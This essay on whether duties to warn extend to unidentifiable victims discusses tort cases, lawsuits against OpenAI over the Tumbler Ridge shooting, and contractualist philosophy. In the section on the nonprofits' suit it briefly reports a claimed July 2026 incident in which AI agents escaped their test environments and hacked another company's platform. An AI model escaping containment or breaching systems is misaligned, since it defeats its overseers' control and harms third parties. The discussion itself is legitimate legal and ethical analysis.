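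*Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016) extended this reasoning to a psychiatrist treating an outpatient. The psychiatrist, Howard Ashby, had seen Jan DeMeerleer for about nine years. DeMeerleer had at times spoken of suicide and killing people, but had never told Ashby of any plan to harm Rebecca Schiering, a former fiancée. In July 2010 DeMeerleer killed Schiering and one of her sons, tried to kill another son, and then killed himself. A majority of the court held that Ashby's relationship with his patient gave him a duty to use the care his profession expects to protect foreseeable victims. The majority left a jury to decide whether Schiering and her sons were foreseeable victims.

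Doctors' organisations objected that a duty to so many people would push therapists into breaking confidences or confining patients who were no danger to anyone. Either would be a real harm to patients. But the duty in *Volk* requires only reasonable care, not a warning to the whole city. Often the best way to protect people nobody can name is to see the patient sooner or change the treatment. *Thompson* was right that warning everybody is hard, but that does not mean nothing could be done to protect them.

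### Warnings to customers nobody can name

Manufacturers routinely have to warn people they cannot identify. When they print a label, they don't know who will read it or who would have been hurt without it. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a product is still defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving them out makes it not reasonably safe.

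Courts have applied this to very small risks. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man in Montana contracted polio after taking an oral polio vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic. The risk to an adult was less than one in a million, under a tenth of the risk to each person in case B. But a federal appeals court held that the manufacturer had a duty to see that people like him were warned, because his chance of catching polio without the vaccine was about equally small, so he had a real choice. When a doctor prescribes a drug for a patient, the company can usually satisfy its duty by warning the doctor. At the clinic no doctor was weighing the risk for each person, so the warning had to reach the public.

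The Restatement's guidance on allergies comes close to weighing probability against severity. A seller generally has to warn of an ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it, but the more severe the reaction, the fewer people it takes, so a rare fatal reaction may require a warning even if an equally rare rash would not. This partly addresses the worry about information overload that Rheingold and Feinglass describe, and it does so without making anyone's claim depend on whether the seller could have identified them.

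Courts treat the vaccine maker and the county differently mainly because the maker sold the product that caused the harm. The county and the therapists only failed to stop someone else from causing harm, so courts look for a special relationship, and some also look for an identifiable victim. This distinction, like Kelleher's between new and existing risks, depends on who caused the danger, not how widely it is spread. American law therefore offers little support for a general rule that people owe warnings only to victims they can identify.

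### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

An AI company can resemble both a therapist who hears a threat and a manufacturer whose product may have contributed to it. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a later lawsuit cited in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to involve the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

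On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school and killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. Six of the eight victims were children, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Around two dozen other people were injured.

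O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, sixteen days after the shooting. She wrote that, from what the company could see in June 2025, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for going to the police. In the months before the letter, it had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement and made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention "the target, means, and timing" in a conversation. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police. O'Leary also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

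Of the three details that a user no longer has to supply, means and timing are evidence of how likely an attack is and how soon it may come. A target is also evidence, since a person who has chosen one may be further along. The company can also use it to identify whom to warn, but that matters only if the warning is going to the victim. The police could have visited Van Rootselaar without knowing whom she might shoot, just as the mother in *Thompson* could have watched her son without knowing which child he had in mind.

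Looser criteria will produce more false alarms. O'Leary points out that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products, and that the company has to protect their privacy as well as public safety. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 alarming accounts in a year and ten of the users will go on to kill someone. Reporting every account would send the police to 9,990 people who would not have killed anyone, some of them ill or writing fiction. A company therefore needs some way to shorten the list. Requiring a named target would do that, but it would miss many school shooters if they often have no particular victim in mind.

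Seven families sued OpenAI in federal court in California on 29 April, alleging that the company had decided not to warn the police and that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous (Field 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*). Thirty more plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). In September, teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school accused OpenAI of a "conscious decision" to stay silent (The Straits Times 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). British Columbia joined them in October, alleging that the company's leaders rejected their own staff's recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written to the town in the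 spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police to the account.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes dozens of September motions in which the company said that British Columbia's courts were better placed to judge matters of local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools.

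OpenAI also asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), citing TechCrunch, quotes the company as denying that it has the same special duty as "a psychotherapist whose patient makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person". According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI makes a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and says it could not have known what the gunman planned.

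The comparison with a psychotherapist contains two separate points. One is that OpenAI does not treat patients and so lacks the relationship on which *Tarasoff* was based. A chatbot company has no clinical training and no appointments, and it cannot commit anybody to hospital. On the other hand, it had a system for detecting dangerous users and people whose job was to decide whether to call the police, which is more than most businesses have. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures support its claim that the product tried to discourage her, but the plaintiffs could also cite them to show how often the danger came up. (An automatic refusal does not mean that any person at the company knew of it.)

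There was also no readily identifiable victim. This could be a serious obstacle if a court followed *Thompson*, unless the families could show that the chats pointed to a group such as the pupils of one school. A court that reasoned as in *Volk* would ask only whether somebody like them was a foreseeable victim. The families can also try to avoid the problem by arguing that ChatGPT is a defective product, since a manufacturer can be liable without knowing whom its product will hurt.

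Canadian law might be less strict than California's about whether potential victims must be identifiable. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a case from British Columbia, an accused man told a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer that he planned to kidnap, rape and kill sex workers in one district of Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the psychiatrist to disclose the plan and treated the women as an identifiable group, although no one could say which of them he would attack. The judges thought a general threat against everyone in a city might be too vague, but that disclosure could still be justified if the harm was extremely serious and imminent. They therefore treated identifiability as one consideration that the gravity of a threat can outweigh. The case concerned when a professional may break a confidence, not when anyone must, so it would not settle whether OpenAI had a duty.

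By 7 December 2026 the court had not ruled on the duty to warn. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all of the chat logs secret and ordered the release of court documents that describe them, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. She wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems. If the litigation keeps that focus, it may depend more on what the product did than on whom the company should have warned.

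### A lawsuit about a danger to everyone

The victims at Tumbler Ridge were statistical beforehand, but their families can now name them and sue on that basis. No one can do this for a danger that threatens everyone and has not yet happened. A group of nonprofits faced this problem on 12 November 2026, when it asked a state court in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing more advanced AI.

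The consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists developing superintelligence and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control among the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. According to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), they want the court to forbid any system more capable than the companies' best on the day the nonprofits filed suit.

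Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is not about a lack of warning, and it relies heavily on public statements by the companies' own leaders. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and in 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Few manufacturers have given warnings as stark as these. But a person who reads them cannot opt out of the danger the way a patient can decline a vaccine. In product law, a warning does not usually excuse a seller who could have removed the danger with a reasonable design change.

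To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. California's voters added that condition in 2004 to stop lawyers from suing businesses on behalf of people who had lost nothing. A small chance of dying in a future catastrophe does not obviously meet that condition. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim a more ordinary loss, which is that they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the acute harms that the companies' models threaten to cause.

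California's courts may accept this. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue under the law if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission, provided the spending was separate from the lawsuit. The doctors' association in that case had used staff time to respond to an insurer's policy. Federal courts are stricter. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against something it opposes.

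So the case may be heard because the plaintiffs lost some staff time, although what they most want to prevent is the death of everyone. The plaintiffs point to harm that has already happened, including an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform. Later in the case, a judge might accept that such incidents cost the plaintiffs money but still think that they justify tighter security rather than a freeze. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of AI systems getting round safety controls credible but considers the claims about existential threats speculative.

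Shared danger poses an even more direct problem for public nuisance law. In California a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person, which excludes anyone who suffers just what the rest of the public suffers. If a factory's smoke drifts over a whole town, a resident whose greenhouse it ruins can sue, but one who only breathes it like everybody else may not be able to. The rule protects businesses from thousands of separate suits over the same smoke. Applied strictly to a risk of human extinction, it would prevent anyone from suing, because everybody would lose the same thing.

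A court that wants to influence a risk like the one in case C has to act before anyone is hurt. In case B, the families of about 100 dead people could sue afterwards, and the prospect of paying them would give the company a reason to issue the warning. In case C, a single 1 in 100,000 chance threatens all 10 million people together, so there will most likely never be a claim. If the disaster does happen, no company could pay for it. The plaintiffs cite a filing with the US securities regulator in which Anthropic acknowledges that the whole insurance industry may be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If everyone died, there would be nobody to bring a claim and no court to hear it.

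The law usually answers this problem by letting public officials sue on everyone's behalf. California's attorney general can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without having lost any money, and public authorities can sue over a nuisance without showing a special injury. Other states have already gone to court over AI. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models after that filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. In mid-November the Florida request was still pending, and no court had ruled on the nonprofits' case.

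## The view that a person's claim to a warning shrinks with that person's risk

Someone who knows of a danger spread across many people may owe each of them a warning. But a person with a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying seems to have a weaker claim to a warning than a person who is about to die. Ex ante contractualists, who judge each person's complaint by that person's prospects, hold that the claim shrinks in proportion to the risk.

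Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, counts Aaron James and Johann Frick among the defenders of this view. In 2012 James, like several other philosophers, objected to giving the eventual victims' complaints the full weight of their harm. They argued that contractualists would then have to forbid aviation and bridge building, because somebody nearly always gets hurt. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, developed the ex ante alternative in detail. Scanlon originally judged complaints ex post but later changed his position, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

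### How to measure a complaint

For a decision about whether to warn, the method has four steps:

1. List everyone whom the warning or the silence would affect, including the person who would have to speak.
2. For each of them, multiply every harm they might suffer by its probability, and add up the results for that one person.
3. Find the largest total that anyone has under silence, and the largest that anyone has under the warning.
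4. Choose the option whose largest total is smaller.

The second step adds up one person's possible harms. No step adds one person's total to another's.

Frick's main argument for the method uses a choice between two vaccines for a million children, like the one in Żuradzki's example. The first leaves every child alive but with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a separate 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed. Suppose a doctor had only one child to treat, Ann. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) assigns values to the outcomes: 0 for death, 8 for life with a paralysed leg and 10 for full health. The first vaccine then gives Ann 8 for certain, and the second gives her an expected 9.99, so a doctor who cared only about Ann would choose the second.

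Each of the million children faces the same odds, so the doctor can truthfully tell every parent that the second vaccine was the best choice for their child. Frick thinks the doctor should use it even though about 1,000 children will die.

A third vaccine would also fail 1,000 children, but the doctor knows beforehand from their genes which ones. Each of them faces certain death, so their objections are not discounted, and the doctor should accept a million paralysed legs rather than use this vaccine. The expected number of deaths is the same for the second and third vaccines, but it matters to Frick that with the third "there is someone whom we know will die".

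### Why patients come before prevention

In Frick's version of the mine example, one miner, Jones, will die without a rescue. The money for the rescue could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, which would save two lives on average. If the choice were between Jones and one of those miners, nearly everyone would save Jones. Adding 99 more miners with the same small risk does not strengthen any individual miner's claim, so a contractualist who refuses to add claims together should still save Jones.

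Frick applied this argument to HIV in a chapter of *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*. Suppose a clinic can treat 100 patients who would otherwise die, or spend the money on prevention that cuts the risk of dying of AIDS from 0.3% to 0.1% for 100,000 healthy people. Prevention would save 200 people on average. But each healthy person's complaint is only 0.2% as strong as that of a patient facing certain death, so the patients come first.

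Frick rejects replies like Brock and Wikler's, which appeal to how ill some of the healthy people will later become. Nobody among the 100,000 has more than a 0.2% stake in the decision, and the fact that somebody in a group that large will probably die does not increase anyone's stake. Frick argues that treating it as if it did means aggregating across "different possible worlds", combining one person's bad luck in one possible future with another person's in a different one.

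On this view, identified victims have priority because their risk is high, and people at intermediate risk have intermediate claims. If prevention would remove the whole risk, a healthy person with a 20% chance of dying of AIDS has a claim a hundred times as strong as someone with a 0.2% chance. The view also supports prevention aimed at the people in most danger. The California court in *Thompson* drew a sharper line between victims whom officials could readily identify and everyone else.

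### What a warning may cost

In case A, each of the 100 people has a complaint about certain death, so the person who knows of the danger must accept any burden clearly smaller than death, such as losing a job.

In case B, the strongest complaint against silence is one user's complaint about a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from the contaminant. Suppose people would on average give up $100 to get rid of such a risk. Then 100,000 of them would together give up $10 million to prevent one expected death, and economists would say that they value a statistical death at $10 million. The $10 million is only an illustration, but it makes each person's complaint in case B easy to price:

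$10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = $100

A duty to warn therefore survives in case B only if the warning costs no single person more than about $100.

Suppose a chemist at the company discovers the contaminant and would lose $80,000 in earnings by going public. On this view, the chemist's complaint against having to speak is 800 times as strong as any one user's complaint against silence, so the chemist may keep quiet even though about 100 people will die. Someone who added up the users' claims would compare the $80,000 with $1 billion (10 million people times $100) and conclude that the chemist must speak.

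The burden of giving a warning is decisive on this view because the claims of the people at risk cannot be added together to outweigh it. Exposing another 10 million people to the contaminant would double the expected deaths but leave the limit at $100. Adding people can even weaken the duty, as in the example of the 100 labourers and the landmine, which Suikkanen takes from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. In that version, the only person who can clear the mine would catch pneumonia, a harm one-tenth as bad as the injury to the labourer who steps on it. Each labourer has a 1% chance of the injury, so each has a complaint only one-tenth as strong as the helper's, and the helper need not clear the mine. With five labourers in the field, each would have a 20% chance of the injury and a complaint twice as strong as the helper's. The helper would then have to clear the mine, though it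 would still injure exactly one person if left in place. If shouting from the window would keep everyone out of the field, the helper would have to shout in either case.

Many warnings take little effort, and the person giving them can often reduce any loss or share it with others. If there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the company will find out who spoke, the chemist's expected loss is $80 and the duty returns. The duty also returns if the users compensate the chemist. One cent from each of them would raise $100,000, and each would get $100 worth of safety in exchange. So a government can create a duty to warn where there was none by protecting whistleblowers.

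But this view makes the duty to warn depend on how the cost is divided, which is odd. If a company with a million equal shareholders has to spend $50 million on notices, each shareholder loses $50 and the company must warn. If one family owns the whole company, the family loses $50 million and the company need not warn. A contractualist could reply that $50 million may make little difference to a very rich family's life, or that people who sell a dangerous product have a weaker objection to paying for the warning. Both replies are reasonable, but the second would not apply to an outsider who discovered the danger without causing it.

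The $100 is also an average. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) objects that the ex ante approach ignores differences in people's attitudes to risk, so some people could reasonably reject the threshold it sets. A cautious user might pay $500 to avoid the contaminant. If that user's complaint is weighed at $500 instead of the average, the limit in case B rises to $500, and the most anxious person in the population sets it for everyone. The article instead proposes adjusting the calculation for people's risk preferences.

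### Rules that everyone would accept beforehand

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because of rules that look good to everyone at first but turn out terribly for a few. Suppose a country picks a tiny number of people by lot and forces them into painful and dangerous medical experiments. Everyone might expect to gain from this rule beforehand, since the research would help millions and the chance of being picked is very small. Yet hardly anyone thinks that this expected gain makes the rule permissible.

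Frick answers with a decomposition test, which divides a policy into the acts it requires. Each act must be justifiable to each person at the time someone performs it. Drawing the names might pass, but forcing the chosen person into the laboratory fails, because by then one identified person faces serious harm and nobody else has nearly as much to lose. The risky vaccine passes because the doctors don't have to do anything more to the unlucky children after the injection.

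The test matters for warnings because people often learn more about a danger over time. Suppose a water company decides never to contact individual customers about test results. This saves each customer $150 and adds a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, valued at $100, so each expects to gain $50. Later, a test shows that the water in one house will kill the family living there. The family's complaint is now about certain death, and the company cannot justify staying silent by saying that the family once stood to gain from the policy.

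The test weakens the argument from Ann's case. Frick defends the risky vaccine because it is best for every child beforehand. The lottery for experiments may also be best for everyone beforehand, but it fails the test. So being in everyone's interest is not enough to justify a policy with several stages. Frick can limit the argument to single acts, but much then depends on what counts as one act.

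In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) doubts that the ex ante view is a real alternative to adding up costs and benefits. If people choose principles before they know how they will fare, and the risks and benefits are spread evenly, each will choose the principle with the best expected result for them, which will be roughly the one that maximises total well-being. If people instead know how they will fare, somebody will reject almost any principle that allows serious risks. Fried concludes that contractualists cannot regulate ordinary risky conduct without making the trade-offs between people that they set out to avoid.

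The chemist's case illustrates the first half of this dilemma. Suppose the 10 million users agree on a rule about warnings before anyone knows which of them will discover the contaminant. Under a rule that requires the warning, each user has a 1 in 10 million chance of losing the $80,000, an expected cost of less than a cent, and gains $100 worth of safety. They would all choose that rule, and would do so as long as the cost to the discoverer stayed below $1 billion, the same limit that adding up everyone's claims gives.

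So the limit is $1 billion if the users choose a rule in advance and $100 if the chemist's choice is judged when it arises. The decomposition test seems to support the lower figure, because the chemist knows by then who will pay. Fried accepts that the ex ante view can differ from aggregation when people know beforehand that the risks and benefits are uneven, but thinks this is the exception in cases of bodily harm. It may be more common with warnings, since the person who has to speak usually knows that they are the one who must.

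### Does it matter whether anyone knows the names?

Rüger argues that ex ante contractualism lets the number of people affected matter even when there is only one act to judge. In one case, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. Twenty-five of the boxes are made of heavy glass, and the last, which holds a hostage called Zeta, is made of ordinary glass. Someone has to choose whether the villain shoots at Zeta's box, which will kill Zeta, or at the other boxes, which will kill no one but will permanently disfigure all 25 people inside with broken glass. Contractualists will save Zeta, because none of the others has nearly as much to lose.

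Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. Rüger scores death as 0, full health as 10 and life with the disfigurement as 9.5, so each hostage's expected score is:

- If the villain shoots at the weak box: 25/26 × 10 = 9.62
- If the villain shoots at the other boxes: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52

Every hostage has better prospects if the villain kills whoever is in the weak box, so an ex ante contractualist has to choose that option. With 20 boxes instead of 26, the scores would be 9.5 and 9.525, and the contractualist would have to save the person in the weak box. Only the number of people who might be disfigured would have changed, while the injuries each person might suffer would be the same. Rüger thinks contractualism was meant to avoid this kind of aggregation.

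Frick calls it "counting the numbers without aggregating", and the calculation does avoid combining one hostage's injuries with another's. Each hostage would make the same choice out of self-interest. But somebody is already in the weak box and will die to spare other people a much smaller harm. It is hard to see why painting the glass should make this acceptable.

The same problem arises when a list of names is lost. In another of Rüger's cases, doctors have tested a million children and found exactly 1,000 whom a vaccine cannot save, but a computer failure has destroyed the record of which ones. On the ex ante view, the doctors may not use the vaccine while they have the names, but may use it once they have lost them. In case B, if a laboratory had identified the 100 people whom the contaminant would kill, the chemist would have to give up the $80,000 to warn them. If the laboratory then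 lost the file, the chemist could keep quiet, although the same 100 people would die.

Frick has a partial answer. In a similar case, an expensive test could reveal which children a vaccine would fail, and Frick thinks doctors may vaccinate without the test because there are reasonable limits on what they must spend on information. This suggests that they would have to use a cheap test, so a company could not escape its duty by refusing to look at a list it already had. The answer does not help when the list has been permanently lost.

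Steuwer proposes a version of the view that avoids this result. It discounts a complaint only for objective chance, or chance in the world, and not for ignorance about who the victim is. In Dust, the Californian with the genetic predisposition can object to certain death even though nobody knows who they are, and that complaint outweighs Bob Johnson's complaint about losing a leg. In Wheel, where chance will pick the victim, each Californian's complaint is discounted to reflect a 1 in 40 million chance of being picked, and Steuwer accepts that the government may spin the wheel to save Bob's leg.

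If the contaminant in case B kills people with an undiscovered susceptibility, Steuwer's version gives each of them a full complaint, and the chemist must warn people. If it kills purely by chance, the limit is still $100. Steuwer's version has the same drawback as Hare's distinction, because the chemist may be unable to find out which is true.

People hurt by useful but risky practices seem to deserve reasonable compensation, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why. In case B, a user's complaint is worth $100 on this view before the contaminant does any harm, but the family of a user it killed would expect the company to pay much more.

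### How many deaths one certain death can outweigh

If people's claims are never added together, one certain death outweighs any number of deaths whose risk is spread thinly enough. Francis objects to this with the choice between Ted and the 800 New Yorkers, and then with a more extreme case. A quintillion people in the Andromeda galaxy will enter a lottery that kills a trillion of them, so each has a one in a million chance of dying. This can be prevented only if Ted loses his left hand. The ex ante view seems to favour saving the hand, because Ted's loss would be certain and each Andromedan's risk is tiny. Francis thinks this is enough to refute the view.

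Frick agrees that the view can go too far. If 1,000 miners would benefit from the safety work instead of 100, saving Jones would lead to about 20 deaths on average, and Frick thinks that if the number of expected deaths is high enough, one ought to let Jones die. Frick explains this by saying that contractualism, which concerns what each person can demand, covers only part of morality. We also have reasons to care about how an act affects people's overall well-being, and these can outweigh the strongest individual complaint.

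This would change the verdict on the chemist. No single user could demand a warning that costs $80,000, but 100 expected deaths would still be a strong reason to give one. So by staying silent, the chemist might act wrongly without wronging any particular person. That is plausible for a danger as diffuse as the one in case B, but it means that individual complaints no longer determine whether there is a duty to warn.

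Rüger considers the reply ad hoc. A theory is hard to test if its defenders can appeal to other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer, and contractualists who judge complaints ex post could use the same reply. The reply does not help with the opaque boxes either, because considering overall well-being there also favours killing the person in the weak box.

Francis argues that the extra reasons would make the ex ante part unnecessary. They would have to allow adding up deaths, to explain why 800 New Yorkers matter more than Ted, but not headaches, because otherwise enough headaches would outweigh a death. We could already use an account that met both conditions to weigh small risks against certain harms, so we would not need a separate theory that gives a different answer and has to be overruled.

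Francis's preferred account starts from partial aggregation, the view that many fairly serious harms can together outweigh a worse one, but trivial harms never can. Enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, for example, but no number of headaches can. A 1 in 100,000 chance of death could count as trivial because death is so unlikely, or as serious because the possible harm is death. Francis argues that it should count as serious when we decide whether such claims can be added up, although each claim is still small. The 10 million small claims in case B could then add up to something like 100 deaths, enough to outweigh the chemist's $80,000. The annoyance of 10 million people at hearing the warning would presumably still be too trivial to count against saving a life.

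## The view that the harm sets the strength of the claim, however unlikely it is

Ex post contractualists would require the chemist to speak up. A user whom the contaminant kills has lost far more than $100 worth of safety, and on this view, that user's complaint is no weaker because everyone's chance of dying was tiny beforehand.

### Someone will be the person who dies

In his 1982 essay "Contractualism and Utilitarianism", Scanlon compares two ways of running a society. One produces the highest average well-being but leaves a few people, the Losers, extremely badly off. The other has a lower average, but nobody does nearly as badly. A selfish person with an equal chance of being anyone might gamble on the first, but Scanlon thinks the Losers could reasonably object to it. An answer to them would have to point to what some other individual would give up under the alternative. It would not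 be enough that a great many people would each be slightly better off under the first.

*What We Owe to Each Other* applied the same approach to risk. As Suikkanen explains it, people compare principles by their foreseeable results and ask what objections someone in each resulting position could raise. If a principle permits silence in case B, one of those positions belongs to a user who dies of the contaminant, though nobody can say beforehand who that will be.

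Reibetanz Moreau argued in 1998 that if we know a principle will harm someone, that person's complaint should reflect "the full magnitude of the harm", whether or not we can identify them. In her landmine example, the helper must therefore accept pneumonia to clear the mine, however many labourers are in the field.

This view treats cases A and B alike. Without a warning, somebody in B will almost certainly die, so in both cases the strongest complaint against silence comes from someone who would die. The chemist must therefore accept any burden clearly smaller than death, including the loss of $80,000. It would make no difference if a laboratory had a list of the 100 victims, or if it then lost the list.

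The view reaches this result without adding anyone's claims together. The chemist would have the same duty if the contaminant were certain to kill one user instead of about 100. The number of deaths matters only if there are also deaths on the other side, in which case some contractualists let the number break the tie.

### Air travel and other ordinary risks

The same reasoning seems to forbid air travel. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Richard Endörfer imagines 10 million people who live under flight paths but never fly. Each has a one in a million chance of being hit by plane debris in their lifetime, so about ten of them will be hit. One is Jeb, an Amish farmer whom Endörfer borrows from the philosopher Rahul Kumar. If the debris kills Jeb, his complaint against allowing air travel is that he loses his life, and no passenger would lose nearly as much by staying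 on the ground.

This view would also rule out driving and large building projects, since they kill people sooner or later. In Frick's example, the doctors would have to choose the vaccine that leaves every child with a paralysed leg. Most people find these conclusions hard to accept, which is the main reason many contractualists moved to the ex ante view.

Scanlon's original answer was that a risky project may go ahead if the people running it take reasonable precautions. Aaron James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, doubts that an ex post contractualist can say this. The burden of taking further precautions must be weighed like any other, and it will not outweigh somebody's early death. Explaining why the precautions are enough seems to require appealing to how small the remaining risk is, which an ex post contractualist cannot do.

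Endörfer defends the view by arguing that it forbids less than critics suppose. If debris from a plane takes off Jeb's arm and $500,000 would fully make up for it, an airline that pays him may keep flying. If speeding ambulances kill one person but save two, the larger number can decide because there are deaths on both sides. Neither reply helps if the debris kills Jeb and the flights only take other people on holiday. Endörfer accepts that in that case planes should perhaps not fly over people's homes, and thinks it would be callous to say otherwise.

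Endörfer also limits the view to foreseeable harms, meaning those that at least one person is nearly certain to suffer. In the simplest case, a harm is supposed to qualify when each of *n* people faces a risk of about 1 in *n*. But if the risks are independent, the chance that anybody gets hurt is only 63%, as in Steuwer's example of the guns over California. The expected number of victims would have to rise from one to several before a victim is nearly certain. Case B easily meets both the 1-in-*n* condition and the stricter requirement of near certainty.

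The problem of ordinary risks is less serious for a duty to warn than for a ban, because an airline can warn people about falling debris and still fly, though a warning is little use to Jeb, who has to farm outdoors. The view would also require a great many warnings, because the irritation of reading one more label cannot outweigh even one foreseeable death, however many millions of people have to read it. The judges in *Thompson* feared that people would ignore so many warnings. An ex post contractualist can share this worry if the extra warnings would cause deaths, for example by making people miss the important ones.

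### When the size of the group changes the answer

Steuwer argues that the ex post view also gives different answers depending on who makes the decision. In one example, a pollutant in California's groundwater will cause every resident to lose a little finger. A chemical can neutralise it, but gives each person an independent 1 in 40 million chance of dying. If the state government releases the chemical, there is a 63% chance that somebody dies, which is high enough for the complaint against releasing it to outweigh the loss of a finger. If Santa Barbara County releases it for its roughly 450,000 residents, the chance is only slightly over 1%, which may not be high enough. So every county could be allowed to do what the state may not, although each resident faces the same risk either way.

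The same thing could happen with warnings. Suppose the 10 million users in case B live in 100,000 villages of 100 people, and each village has a doctor who knows about the contaminant. The chance that anyone in a particular village will die is about 0.1%. Each doctor might conclude that the burden of speaking outweighs such a small chance, and if all of them stay silent, about 100 people will die.

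A contractualist can reply that Scanlon's theory assesses general principles. A principle that lets every village doctor keep quiet will certainly have victims, even if no single doctor's silence is likely to harm anyone. This seems a good answer to the problem of the villages, but it makes the problem of ordinary risks worse. A principle that permits people to drive to the shops will lead to some deaths, even though any one person's drive will almost certainly kill nobody.

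Steuwer raises another difficulty with a principle called Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. Under this principle, we should treat two cases alike if they have the same expected loss and differ only in how the possible losses are spread across outcomes. Ex post contractualists have reason to like this principle, since a death is no less bad for the person who dies when others die too. But they also need a way to handle cases in which perhaps nobody will die. Steuwer suggests ranking people by how badly they turn out to fare, and discounting the complaint for each place in the ranking by the chance that the person in it will be unharmed.

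In case B, the worst-off user then has a complaint about certain death, and so, for practical purposes, do the next 50 or so. The person in 100th place has about an even chance of dying, and the person in 120th place about a 3% chance. In case C, where all 10 million die together or nobody does, everyone in the ranking has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. The strongest complaint in C is therefore very weak, although the expected number of deaths is 100 in both cases. To treat the two cases alike, an ex post contractualist would have to add the small complaints together, and it is then hard to explain why the World Cup viewers may not add theirs together against Jones.

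### Discounting for chance but not for ignorance

Steuwer's own view discounts complaints for objective chance but not for ignorance. It is meant to keep what is right about the ex post view without forbidding ordinary risks. Before someone tosses a fair coin, heads has a one in two chance, and nothing has settled how the coin will land. Once the coin has landed and is hidden under a hand, the odds still look even, but only because nobody has seen the result. A lottery won by whoever has the earliest birthday in the year is like the covered coin, because most of the players never had a chance, even if nobody knows the birthdays.

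Steuwer uses this difference to separate luckless victims, who might have escaped, from doomed victims, whose fate was settled before anyone acted. The philosopher John Broome has observed that people who lose a lottery have more to complain about if they could never have won. Steuwer thinks the same is true of people who suffer harm they could never have escaped. A doomed victim is also someone to whom a justification can be addressed. A president who releases the dust cloud over California can speak to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", which picks out one person. If a roulette wheel will determine the victim, "the Californian who is going to die" does not yet refer to anyone in particular.

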